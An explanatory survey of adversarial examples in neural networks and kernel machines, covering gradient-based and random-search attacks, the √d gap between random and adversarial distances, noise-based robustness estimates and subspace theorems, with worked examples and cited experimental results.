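# Adversarial examples in neural networks, kernel machines and other classifiers under directed and random search

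## What are adversarial examples, and what does it mean to search for them?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a file, to one of a fixed list of classes. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and many are very accurate on new inputs of the same kind. But a slight, carefully chosen change to an input, even one a person would not notice, can make a classifier that was right about the original wrong about the changed version. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

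In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

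Even if an adversarial example is very close to the original input, it may still be hard to find because it lies in a direction that almost no search would try.

### Scores and boundaries

A classifier f takes a list of d numbers as input. For example, a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. At these inputs, the top two scores are tied or, in the two-class case, the single score is zero.

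Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b, so that it can be drawn as a point on a plane, and the score is 3a + 4b − 5. The decision boundary is then a straight line. The input (1, 1) has a score of 2, so it lies on the positive side. The shortest path to the line meets it at a right angle at (0.76, 0.68), a distance of 0.4. If a circle of radius 0.8 is drawn around the input, a third of its circumference lies beyond the line, so a step of that length in a random direction changes the answer one time in three. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the same picture of a point, a line and a circle to distinguish robustness to an adversary from robustness to noise. When inputs have thousands of coordinates, a random step of the same length is far less likely to cross the boundary.

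### How large is a change?

A norm measures how slight a change δ is by turning its d numbers into a single size. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, ignoring its sign. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4.

The two can rank changes in opposite orders. Brighten all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, and the L-infinity size is 0.1 while the L2 size is 2.8. Turn a single pixel from black to white instead, and both sizes are 1. So the overall brightening is ten times smaller than the single-pixel change by one norm and almost three times larger by the other. The perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attack may make, therefore means little until one knows the norm. (L-infinity budgets for images often appear as fractions such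 as 8/255, because an 8-bit pixel has levels from 0 to 255.)

The adversarial distance r* of an input x is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer:

r* = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the top-scoring class at x + δ differs from the one at x.

For the point (1, 1) above, r* is 0.4 in L2. In L-infinity it is 2/7, about 0.286, because lowering both coordinates together reduces the score by 7 per unit. The nearest adversarial example is a different point in each case. We can calculate these distances exactly because the boundary is straight. Realistic models have curved boundaries, and an attack on one may find a change that works when a smaller change would also work. The size of the change it finds is therefore only an upper bound on r*. To tighten the bound, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use bisection: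 they run an attack at one budget, lower the budget after a success or raise it after a failure, and repeat.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a fixed budget ε. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. If a model gets nine of ten test inputs right, and three of those nine have an adversarial distance below the budget, its true robust accuracy is 60%. If an attack finds only two of the three, the measured figure is 70%. A weak attack therefore makes both adversarial distance and robust accuracy look higher than they are, and most disputes over which kind of model is more robust stem from this problem.

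### Ways of searching

An attack is a search through a set of permitted changes, called the search space. The budget limits how far the search may go. The attacker may also restrict the search to m of the input's d independent directions, for example by changing only one corner of an image.

The crudest method draws changes from a fixed distribution and tries them one after another, without using earlier results. Brownlee's *Random Search* lists "blind random search" as one name for this method, which is also called "pure random search". Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) note that it can serve as a benchmark for more sophisticated methods.

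Score-guided random search also proposes changes at random, but it keeps a change only if the model's score for the right class falls relative to the others. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, applied this method, which Rastrigin had introduced to optimization in 1963, to attacks on images. For an L-infinity budget, their attack begins by laying vertical stripes over the image, each one pixel wide and shifted by +ε or −ε. In every later round it picks a square patch at a random position, draws a new sign for the shift in each colour channel, and queries the model for its scores. It keeps the patch only if this reduces the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. The patches get smaller as the search goes on, and the search stops once the margin is negative. Both this procedure and blind sampling are called "random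 search", and Andriushchenko and colleagues note in a footnote that theirs is not plain sampling within the budget. The difference is large, because accepted patches build on one another and can move the image far in a useful direction.

Directed search uses information about the model to choose the direction of change. Usually that information is a gradient. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when a model with learned parameters θ does badly on an input x whose right class is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a list of d numbers, one per coordinate, and each gives the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. For a neural network, one backward pass through the layers yields the whole list. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then takes a single step:

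x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every coordinate by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. When the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, no L-infinity attack with the same budget can do better. At the point (1, 1), a budget of 0.3 lowers the score from 2 to −0.1. On a model with a curved boundary, the step is only a good guess, because the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict how the loss changes further along.

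Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With step size α, the update is:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

The projection Π moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity, this means clipping each coordinate to the allowed range. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53, and clipping undoes the fourth. Attackers usually start at a random point within the budget and restart several times, keeping the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around individual test images, on networks they had trained, and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers.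 They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture does not show that a model is robust under gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples lie nearby.

Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker can access. A white-box attack has access to the whole model, while a black-box attack can only submit inputs and read the outputs. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between directed and random search, because a black-box attack can also be directed. One example is SPSA, used by Yadav and colleagues, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at two points on opposite sides of the current input, along a random direction, and averaging many such comparisons.

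The word "targeted" has two meanings. In most of the literature, including *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020), a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong class rather than any wrong class. Other writers use "targeted search" for a search that follows the gradient or some other information about the model. Calling the first a "class-targeted attack" and the second a "directed search" avoids confusion. Either can occur without the other, since a gradient attack may accept any wrong class, and Andriushchenko and colleagues run their random search both with and without a chosen class. Class-targeting changes the gradient step only slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the class-targeted step as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)), which moves down the loss for the chosen class t instead of up the loss for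 the correct class.

### Neural networks and kernel machines

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers that come out of the layer before, adds a constant to each, and (except for the last layer) passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function φ, often max(0, z):

f(x) = W_L φ( … φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) … ) + b_L

The matrices W and the vectors b are the learned parameters. Without φ, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so every decision boundary would be flat.

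A kernel machine works by comparison with the training examples x₁, …, x_n:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs, and training sets the weights α_i, one for each example and class. Two kernels account for most of the comparisons with neural networks:

- Gaussian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)
- Laplacian: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / σ)

Here ‖x − z‖ is straight-line distance (some papers use the sum of absolute differences in the Laplacian kernel) and σ is the length scale, the distance over which similarity fades. The Gaussian similarity is higher than the Laplacian at short distances and lower at long ones. At a tenth of a length scale, the Gaussian is 0.995 and the Laplacian is 0.905. At three length scales, they are 0.011 and 0.050. "Kernel machine" covers several training methods, which differ in their loss. The most familiar, the support vector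 machine, uses a loss that penalizes examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. An attacker can compute gradients for all of them. With the Gaussian kernel, the gradient of f is the sum of the terms −α_i K(x, x_i)(x − x_i)/σ², so projected gradient descent runs on a kernel machine as it does on a network.

Adversarial training uses an attack to alter the training inputs and teaches the model to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a min-max problem, which is to choose the model's parameters θ to minimize the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any change within the budget can cause.

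### Early history

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the messages.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked support vector machines and neural networks using gradient descent with a projection step. They first altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a linear support vector machine classified it as a "7", though it looked little like one. They then turned to a more serious task, the detection of malicious PDF files from keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Support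 vector machines with a Gaussian kernel were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much harder still. Biggio and colleagues attributed the networks' apparent robustness to flat regions in their output, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stalls after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the networks became much easier to evade. Even in one of the earliest comparisons of kernel machines and neural networks, it was therefore hard to tell whether a model was robust or the attack had stalled.

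Their attack pushed inputs as far past the boundary as the budget allowed, because they reasoned that a defender could catch inputs that barely crossed it by adjusting the threshold. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published at a conference in 2014, instead looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They coined the term "adversarial example" and found the effect in deep image networks, including AlexNet, which labelled a series of imperceptibly altered photographs "ostrich". The same altered image often fooled other networks too, even ones with a different design or different training data, which made it less likely that the effect was a quirk of one trained model. Szegedy and colleagues noted that sampling at random around a photograph was a poor way to find these images, even though they were very close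 to the originals.

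## Why does blind random search miss adversarial examples that lie close by?

Szegedy and colleagues noted that random sampling gave poor results, and a single flat boundary is enough to show the geometric reason. Suppose the boundary lies at distance r* from an input with d coordinates. The shortest step across has length r* and is perpendicular to the boundary. Any other step crosses only if it moves at least r* in that perpendicular direction, however far it moves in the others.

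### One random step

A random direction is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. We can rotate the axes so that the first one points straight at the boundary. All directions are equally likely, so each squared number averages 1/d, and the first number is typically about 1/√d in size. A random step of length R therefore moves only about R/√d towards or away from the boundary, with equal probability. To have a fair chance of crossing, R must be on the order of √d times r*, the distance to the boundary.

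When d is large, the first number closely follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. This gives

chance of crossing ≈ Φ(−√d · r*/R),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and √d is about 55. For such an image the chances are:

| Length of the random step | Chance that it crosses |
|---|---|
| 100 r* | 29% |
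| 55 r* | 16% |
| 25 r* | 1.3% |
| 10 r* | about 1 in 70 million |
| 5 r* | about 2 in 10²⁹ |

The last two rows use the exact area of the part of the sphere beyond the boundary, because the bell curve is slightly inaccurate that far out. A random change ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one succeeds roughly once in 10⁸ tries.

Much the same happens under the L-infinity norm. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin note in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that if a score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, shifting every coordinate by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows in proportion to d if the average size of the weights stays the same. If the signs of the shifts are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change in the score is smaller than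 the worst one by a factor of √d. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a stress test using only random changes is insufficient.

The contrast also appears in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a linear model with Gaussian inputs. When the model has to perform well on all but a fixed share of the possible changes to an input, the gap between robust and ordinary performance vanishes as the dimension grows. A gap remains in any dimension if the model has to withstand every change.

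### The best of many tries

An attacker can try many random directions, move out along each until the answer changes, and keep the shortest change that worked. The outcome depends on the largest of N components towards the boundary. In units of 1/√d, one component exceeds z with a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2). The largest of N should therefore lie near the z at which N · exp(−z²/2) equals 1, which is √(2 ln N). Hence

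best distance found ≈ r* · √d / √(2 ln N).

Because of the logarithm and the square root, extra tries help very little. For a million directions, √(2 ln N) is 5.3, and the formula gives 10.5 r* for the 32 by 32 image. The approximation slightly overstates the gain, since the largest of a million normal draws is typically about 4.8, which gives 11 or 12 r*. A thousand directions give about 17 r* and a billion about 9 r*. Getting down to 2 r* would take about 10¹⁹⁴ directions, whereas in the plane a third of random steps of length 2 r* cross the line.

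A directed search needs only one gradient here, because when the boundary is flat, the gradient points along the shortest path to it. The limit applies only to a search that tries random directions separately. A search can do much better if it combines many random directions or uses the model's scores to build on earlier successes.

### The √d gap in linear classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of the √d result for linear classifiers. They defined the random distance of an input as the greatest length at which random changes alter the answer with probability at most p. For any p below 1/12, the average random distance is between √d / √(2 ln(2/p)) and √d / √(1 − 12p) times the average adversarial distance. At p = 0.01, these factors are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The proof bounds the area of a spherical cap, the part of a sphere that a plane cuts off, and does not depend on how the classifier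 was trained.

They tested the gap on two tasks. The first was telling 4s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The second was telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 images each for training and testing. They scaled every image to length 1. For each training image, they drew 500 random changes of a given length and searched for the greatest length at which no more than 1% of them altered the answer. They estimated the adversarial distance with a gradient-based search that trades the length of the change against the score.

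At a 1% flip rate, the bell curve gives a more precise estimate than the theorem. Because Φ(−2.33) is 1%, the ratio of random to adversarial distance should be √d/2.33, which is 12 for the digits and 24 for the photographs. The linear classifiers had random and adversarial distances of 0.97 and 0.08 on the digits, a ratio of about 12, and 0.94 and 0.04 on the photographs, a ratio of about 24. These ratios match the predictions very well, though an adversarial distance rounded to 0.04 fits any ratio from about 21 to 27. Support vector machines with polynomial kernels, which have curved boundaries, had similar ratios of roughly 11 and 23.

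These random changes were almost as long as the images. They were also longer than the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. Even so, they left the classifier's answer unchanged 99 times in 100.

Fawzi and colleagues also built an artificial task to isolate the effect of dimension. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and the two kinds differ very slightly in overall brightness. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but it uses only the brightness, not the direction of the line. The brightness difference shrinks as the images grow, which keeps the adversarial distance at 0.1. At 50 by 50 pixels, the random distance is already at least 15 times the adversarial distance.

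### Neural networks under heavy noise

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the result needs testing on them directly. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split three image collections into two-class problems and trained a small network on each. Their attack computed one gradient per image and tried 256 step lengths along it, up to an L2 length of 5. Whenever the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, with maximum lengths of one, two, five and ten times that of the successful change. They ran a similar test on two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

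| Test images | Directed attack succeeds | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The random columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes worked. The first three rows are medians over several class pairs. Even though one success was enough for an image to count, noise five times as long as the directed change usually failed. On ImageNet, where an input has about 150,000 coordinates, noise ten times as long nearly always failed.

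Random noise still succeeds more often than a flat boundary would predict. If the directed change had length r*, the distance to the boundary, then the chance that at least one of 2,000 random changes ten times as long flips a CIFAR-10 image should be about 3 in 100,000. In the experiment, 40% of images were flipped. A likely reason is that an attack with a single gradient overestimates r*. In one example, Sutton and colleagues fooled a network with a change of length 1.94 to a picture of a cat, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 also fooled it. From that success rate, the flat-boundary formula puts the boundary at a distance of about 0.6, a third of the length of the attack's change. For a picture of an aeroplane, the formula gives 0.2, while the attack's change had length 0.39. The boundary may instead bend towards the image further out, and these figures are not enough to tell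 which explanation is right. Either way, the length of the attack's change is only an upper bound on r*, so "ten times the adversarial distance" in this experiment means ten times that upper bound.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that a random change of length up to R crosses a flat boundary with a probability of at most

½ (1 − r*²/R²)^(d/2).

For fixed R/r*, this falls exponentially as d grows. A more general theorem covers curved boundaries whose slope relative to a plane is limited, but the bound weakens as the slope increases.

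Random search misses nearby adversarial examples when there is a margin between the data and the decision boundary, but it can find them when there is none. In one model, each class fills half of a d-dimensional ball, and the flat faces of the two halves touch. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional half-ball lies very near its flat face, so a typical input is only about 1/√d from the boundary. The part of a random step that points toward or away from the boundary also shrinks like 1/√d, so a random step as long as the ball's radius changes the classifier's answer about one time in four, however large d is. If a fixed gap separates the halves, that chance falls to zero exponentially as d grows.

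Adding noise during training did not help much either. When Sutton and colleagues added independent noise of up to ±0.5 to pixel values that run from 0 to 1, test accuracy fell on all nine CIFAR-10 class pairs for which they reported results. The share of correctly classified images that were vulnerable to attack rose on seven of the nine. This measure is coarse because it counts any successful attack up to length 5, so it can't show whether the boundary has moved slightly farther from the images.

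They argue from their theorem that methods which use random noise to detect adversarial weakness need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is right if the noise stays within a fixed multiple of r* and has to produce a misclassified input. But a tester can use much larger noise, count the errors, and infer from the count where the boundary must be.

### Estimating adversarial distance from noise

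Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, took this approach. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts each coordinate by an independent normal amount with standard deviation s. The part of the noise that points at a flat boundary is then itself normal with standard deviation s, whatever the dimension. If a share p of the noisy copies lands on the wrong side, with p below one half, the distance to the nearest error is exactly

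r* = −s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at s = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a 32 by 32 colour image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An error rate of 1% at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies an error 24 times closer, the same ratio as in the photographs of Fawzi and colleagues.

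To test whether the relation holds for networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each test image, the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the straight line given by the formula. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were labelled "miniature poodle" when the noise had a typical length of 31.4. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, so an estimate from one class's errors can miss a much nearer boundary with another class.

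The relation breaks down when the boundary curves strongly, and can then either underestimate or overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the errors fill everything outside a sphere centred on the image. With s = 0.1 and 3,072 coordinates, a sphere of radius 5.7 gives an error rate of 1%, but the nearest error is 5.7 away instead of 0.23. If the errors instead form a thin spike pointing at the image, noise will almost never hit it, although its tip may be very close. A low error rate under noise therefore cannot rule out a nearby adversarial example without some knowledge of the boundary's shape.

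Adversarial training provides real cases of the first kind. Among the networks that Ford and colleagues compared in this way, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with errors further away than the formula gives. An adversarially trained MNIST network departed so far that ranking it against an ordinary network by accuracy under noise gave the wrong order. It withstood small directed changes better, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with s = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this network in effect rounds pixels towards black or white, which blocks small L-infinity changes but does not protect against larger noise.

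The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns the noisy copies, not the original image. If a share p of noisy copies are errors, then at least half of the copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. In the sphere example, the typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from the boundary, although the image at the centre is far from it. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as is possible for a given error rate.

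Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test six published defences that process ImageNet images, including JPEG compression and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that all six rely on gradient masking. None improved accuracy under the noise, which makes no use of gradients and so is unaffected by hiding them. Training on noise moved the nearest errors further away on average, though adversarial training moved them more. This result for noise training is somewhat better than the one Sutton and colleagues obtained, but Ford's group measured the distance to the nearest error found, while Sutton's group measured whether any attack succeeded within a large budget.

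### Failure rates too small for plain sampling

The noise method needs an error rate large enough to measure. Ford and colleagues calculated that, even when s is 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to lie more than 5 away in L2. That rate is too low to check by drawing samples and counting errors.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated rates of this size with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It works as follows for changes drawn uniformly from within a budget:

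1. Draw, say, 10,000 random changes and compute the margin for each (here the right class's lead in score, as in Square Attack).
2. Keep the tenth of the changes with the lowest margins, and take the highest margin among them as the new threshold.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy by a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or rises above the threshold.
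4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the classifier's answer changes, and multiply together the shares that survived each round.

Splitting reaches an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ in eight rounds, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The work grows with the number of rounds, and so with the logarithm of the rarity, whereas plain sampling needs at least 10⁸ draws to expect one hit. Each round starts from the most promising changes of the round before, so the search is not blind, but it needs only the model's scores and no gradient.

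Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough to verify exactly, and this had shown that 172 of 500 specified properties could fail and the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws found no failure for eight of the 172. Splitting found failures for all 172 and none for the other 328. It took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a network with two million parameters for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), its estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. It needed more random steps per round on the CIFAR photographs than on the MNIST digits to reach the same accuracy.

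They also tracked an MNIST network's failure rate during training meant to protect it against L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. The rate fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

A network may have no failures at all, so the procedure stops and returns zero once its running estimate drops below a chosen limit. In the training experiment that limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may occupy a region smaller than any such limit, or one with no volume at all. This hardly matters for inputs that vary by chance, but they say the distance to the nearest failure may be a better measure than the failure rate against an attacker who can follow a gradient.

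## How does the number of directions open to a search affect the distance it finds?

An attacker running a directed search may control only one corner of an image, or may search only a few directions to save queries. Suppose the permitted changes are all the weighted sums of m independent directions in a d-dimensional input space. These changes form a subspace S, and r*_S is the length of the shortest change in S that alters the classifier's answer. When m = d, r*_S equals r*. The results below use the L2 norm unless stated otherwise.

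### The √(d/m) theorem

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied an attacker who has to accept a random subspace but can search it perfectly. For a flat boundary they proved that

r*_S ≈ √(d/m) · r*.

The factor √(d/m) is √d for a single random direction (m = 1) and 1 when all d directions are open to the search (m = d). If m = 0.01d, the factor is 10, so a random subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions contains an adversarial change only ten times as long as the smallest one in the full space, however large d is.

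The proof starts from the unit vector n that points from the input straight at the boundary. A change v moves the input towards the boundary by v·n. Split n into its projection Pn onto S, which is like a shadow, and a remainder at right angles to S. The remainder adds nothing to v·n when v lies in S, so the best change of a given length points along Pn. A step of length t in that direction gains t‖Pn‖, and the input has to gain r*. Hence

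r*_S = r* / ‖Pn‖.

For the score 3a + 4b − 5, the input (1, 1) is 0.4 from the boundary and the vector n is (−0.6, −0.8). If the attacker can change only a, the projection has length 0.6 and the distance is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667. Lowering a by that amount, from 1 to 1/3, brings the score to zero.

The remaining step is to find the length of Pn. Drawing S at random with n fixed is equivalent to fixing S as the first m coordinates and drawing n at random. The squares of n's coordinates add up to 1 and average 1/d each, so the first m of them add up to about m/d, and ‖Pn‖ is about √(m/d).

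The formula is precise for large m and rough for small m, because a sum of many random squares varies little. The full theorem covers a linear classifier with L classes and holds with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ for a chosen δ. Its constants depend on m and δ but not on d. With ten classes, δ = 0.001 and m = 250, r*_S lies between 0.85 and 1.22 times √(d/m) · r* with probability above 97.8%. At m = 1, the range is 0.22 to 1,649 times √d · r*. The upper limit is so high because a single random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary.

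### More tries or more directions

An attacker who tries N random directions separately and keeps the best reaches about √d/√(2 ln N) times r*. Setting this equal to √(d/m) gives m ≈ 2 ln N, so the tries are worth only as many directions as twice their logarithm. For a million tries that is 28, or about 24 after correcting for the formula's slight overstatement. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with d = 3,072, the exchange rate is:

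| Random directions searched together | Best distance | Separate random tries that do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.5 r* | about a thousand |
| 24 | 11.3 r* | about a million |
| 37 | 9.1 r* | about a billion |
| 100 | 5.5 r* | about 10²³ |
| 768 | 2 r* | about 10¹⁹⁴ |

An attacker can search 24 directions together with only 25 queries if the model returns scores that are close to linear near the input. The attacker queries the input itself, then a point a short way along each direction. The changes in score give the slope along each direction, and weighting the directions by their slopes gives the best combination. A blind search would need a million tries to achieve the same result. It counts a direction as a failure if it brings the input only a little closer to the boundary, even though 24 such directions added together would be useful.

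### Curved boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues extended the theorem to curved boundaries. To measure curvature, they considered each point on the boundary between two classes and found, on each side, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies wholly inside that side's region. The smallest radius among all these balls is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q. Balls of any size fit against a flat boundary, so its κ is 0. For a sphere of radius R, κ is 1/R.

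The theorem requires that

κ · r* ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. In other words, q must be at least about 5(d/m) times r*. If so, r*_S lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · r*, widened by the same constants as in the flat case. For m = 0.01d, the balls need a radius of at least 500 r*. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, using the distance to that class. Corners where three classes meet do not count against it, which is important because even linear classifiers have such corners.

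The balls are so large because a search with few directions moves almost parallel to the boundary. To get r* closer to the boundary, it travels √(d/m) · r*, nearly all of it sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R departs from its flat tangent by about s²/2R, which here is (d/m) · r*²/2R. When R is 5(d/m) · r*, the departure is a tenth of r*, too little to change the result much.

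When the condition fails, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance. Suppose the wrong class fills only a ball, so that the boundary curves away from the input, and let m be 0.01d. If the ball's radius is 500 r*, the smallest change that works has length about 11.3 r*, while the formula gives 10 r*. At a radius of about 200 r*, the length is 20 r*. If the ball is any smaller, a typical subspace does not intersect it, and no change within the subspace works, however large.

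Suppose the correct class fills a ball of radius 10 r* and the input lies r* from the surface. Because the boundary curves around the input, the shortest change that crosses it using a random hundredth of the directions is only about 3.6 r* long. If the input is at the centre of the ball, the surface is equally far in every direction, so extra directions don't help the attacker.

Real networks followed the flat formula closely. Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they divided the length of the shortest change they found in a random subspace by the length of the shortest they found in the whole space. At m = d/100, where the formula gives a ratio of 10, the average ratios were 10.5 on MNIST, 11.0 on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 for both ImageNet networks. The attack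 gives only an upper bound on each distance, so the ratio is reliable only if the attack overestimates both distances by about the same factor.

Another demonstration used a subspace built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at many sizes and positions in the image. The subspace had one direction for every 228 in the input, so the formula gives a distance of 15 r*. The best change added a faint jumble of these words to a photograph. The result looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

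These results do not show that the curvature condition holds. Fawzi and colleagues could not compute κ in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except at corners between classes. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover networks that use max(0, z), such as the VGG networks, because their boundaries have creases, and no ball fits into the narrow side of a crease.

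The fit is probably good because κ depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, while a random subspace mixes all directions together. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports the principal curvatures of the boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images, which are the amounts a boundary bends at one point along a set of perpendicular directions. Most were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative. The boundary is therefore nearly flat along almost all directions in a random subspace.

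### When does a small subspace contain an adversarial example?

A random subspace captures about √(m/d) of the gradient's length, but an attacker who chooses the subspace can capture much more. In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, which studies two-class models, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) call a subspace "adversarially viable" if it captures at least a share α of the gradient's length for all but a share δ of inputs. If the boundary is flat and α is 0.5, the subspace contains an adversarial change no longer than 2r* for each of those inputs.

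Their main theorem allows for curvature. Let f be the score, positive on the inputs under attack, so that f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is a first estimate of the distance to the boundary, exact if the score is linear. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and its length is at least β except on a share γ of the inputs. Then for any budget ε up to αβ/L,

share of inputs fooled ≥ (share with f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

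If S is random, the left side is an average over subspaces. The proof considers a step of length ε along the gradient's projection onto S, in the direction that lowers the score. If the gradient were constant, this step would lower the score by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖. Changes in the gradient can undo at most Lε²/2 of that decrease, which is no more than half of it if ε is below αβ/L. Without that limit on ε the theorem fails, and the counterexample is again a wrong class that fills a ball the subspace may miss. Dohmatob and colleagues also proved a limit on how many inputs the subspace can fool. If f is convex and the subspace never captures more than a share α of the gradient, it can fool only inputs whose estimated distance is at most αε. So a subspace's alignment with the gradients matters more than its number of directions.

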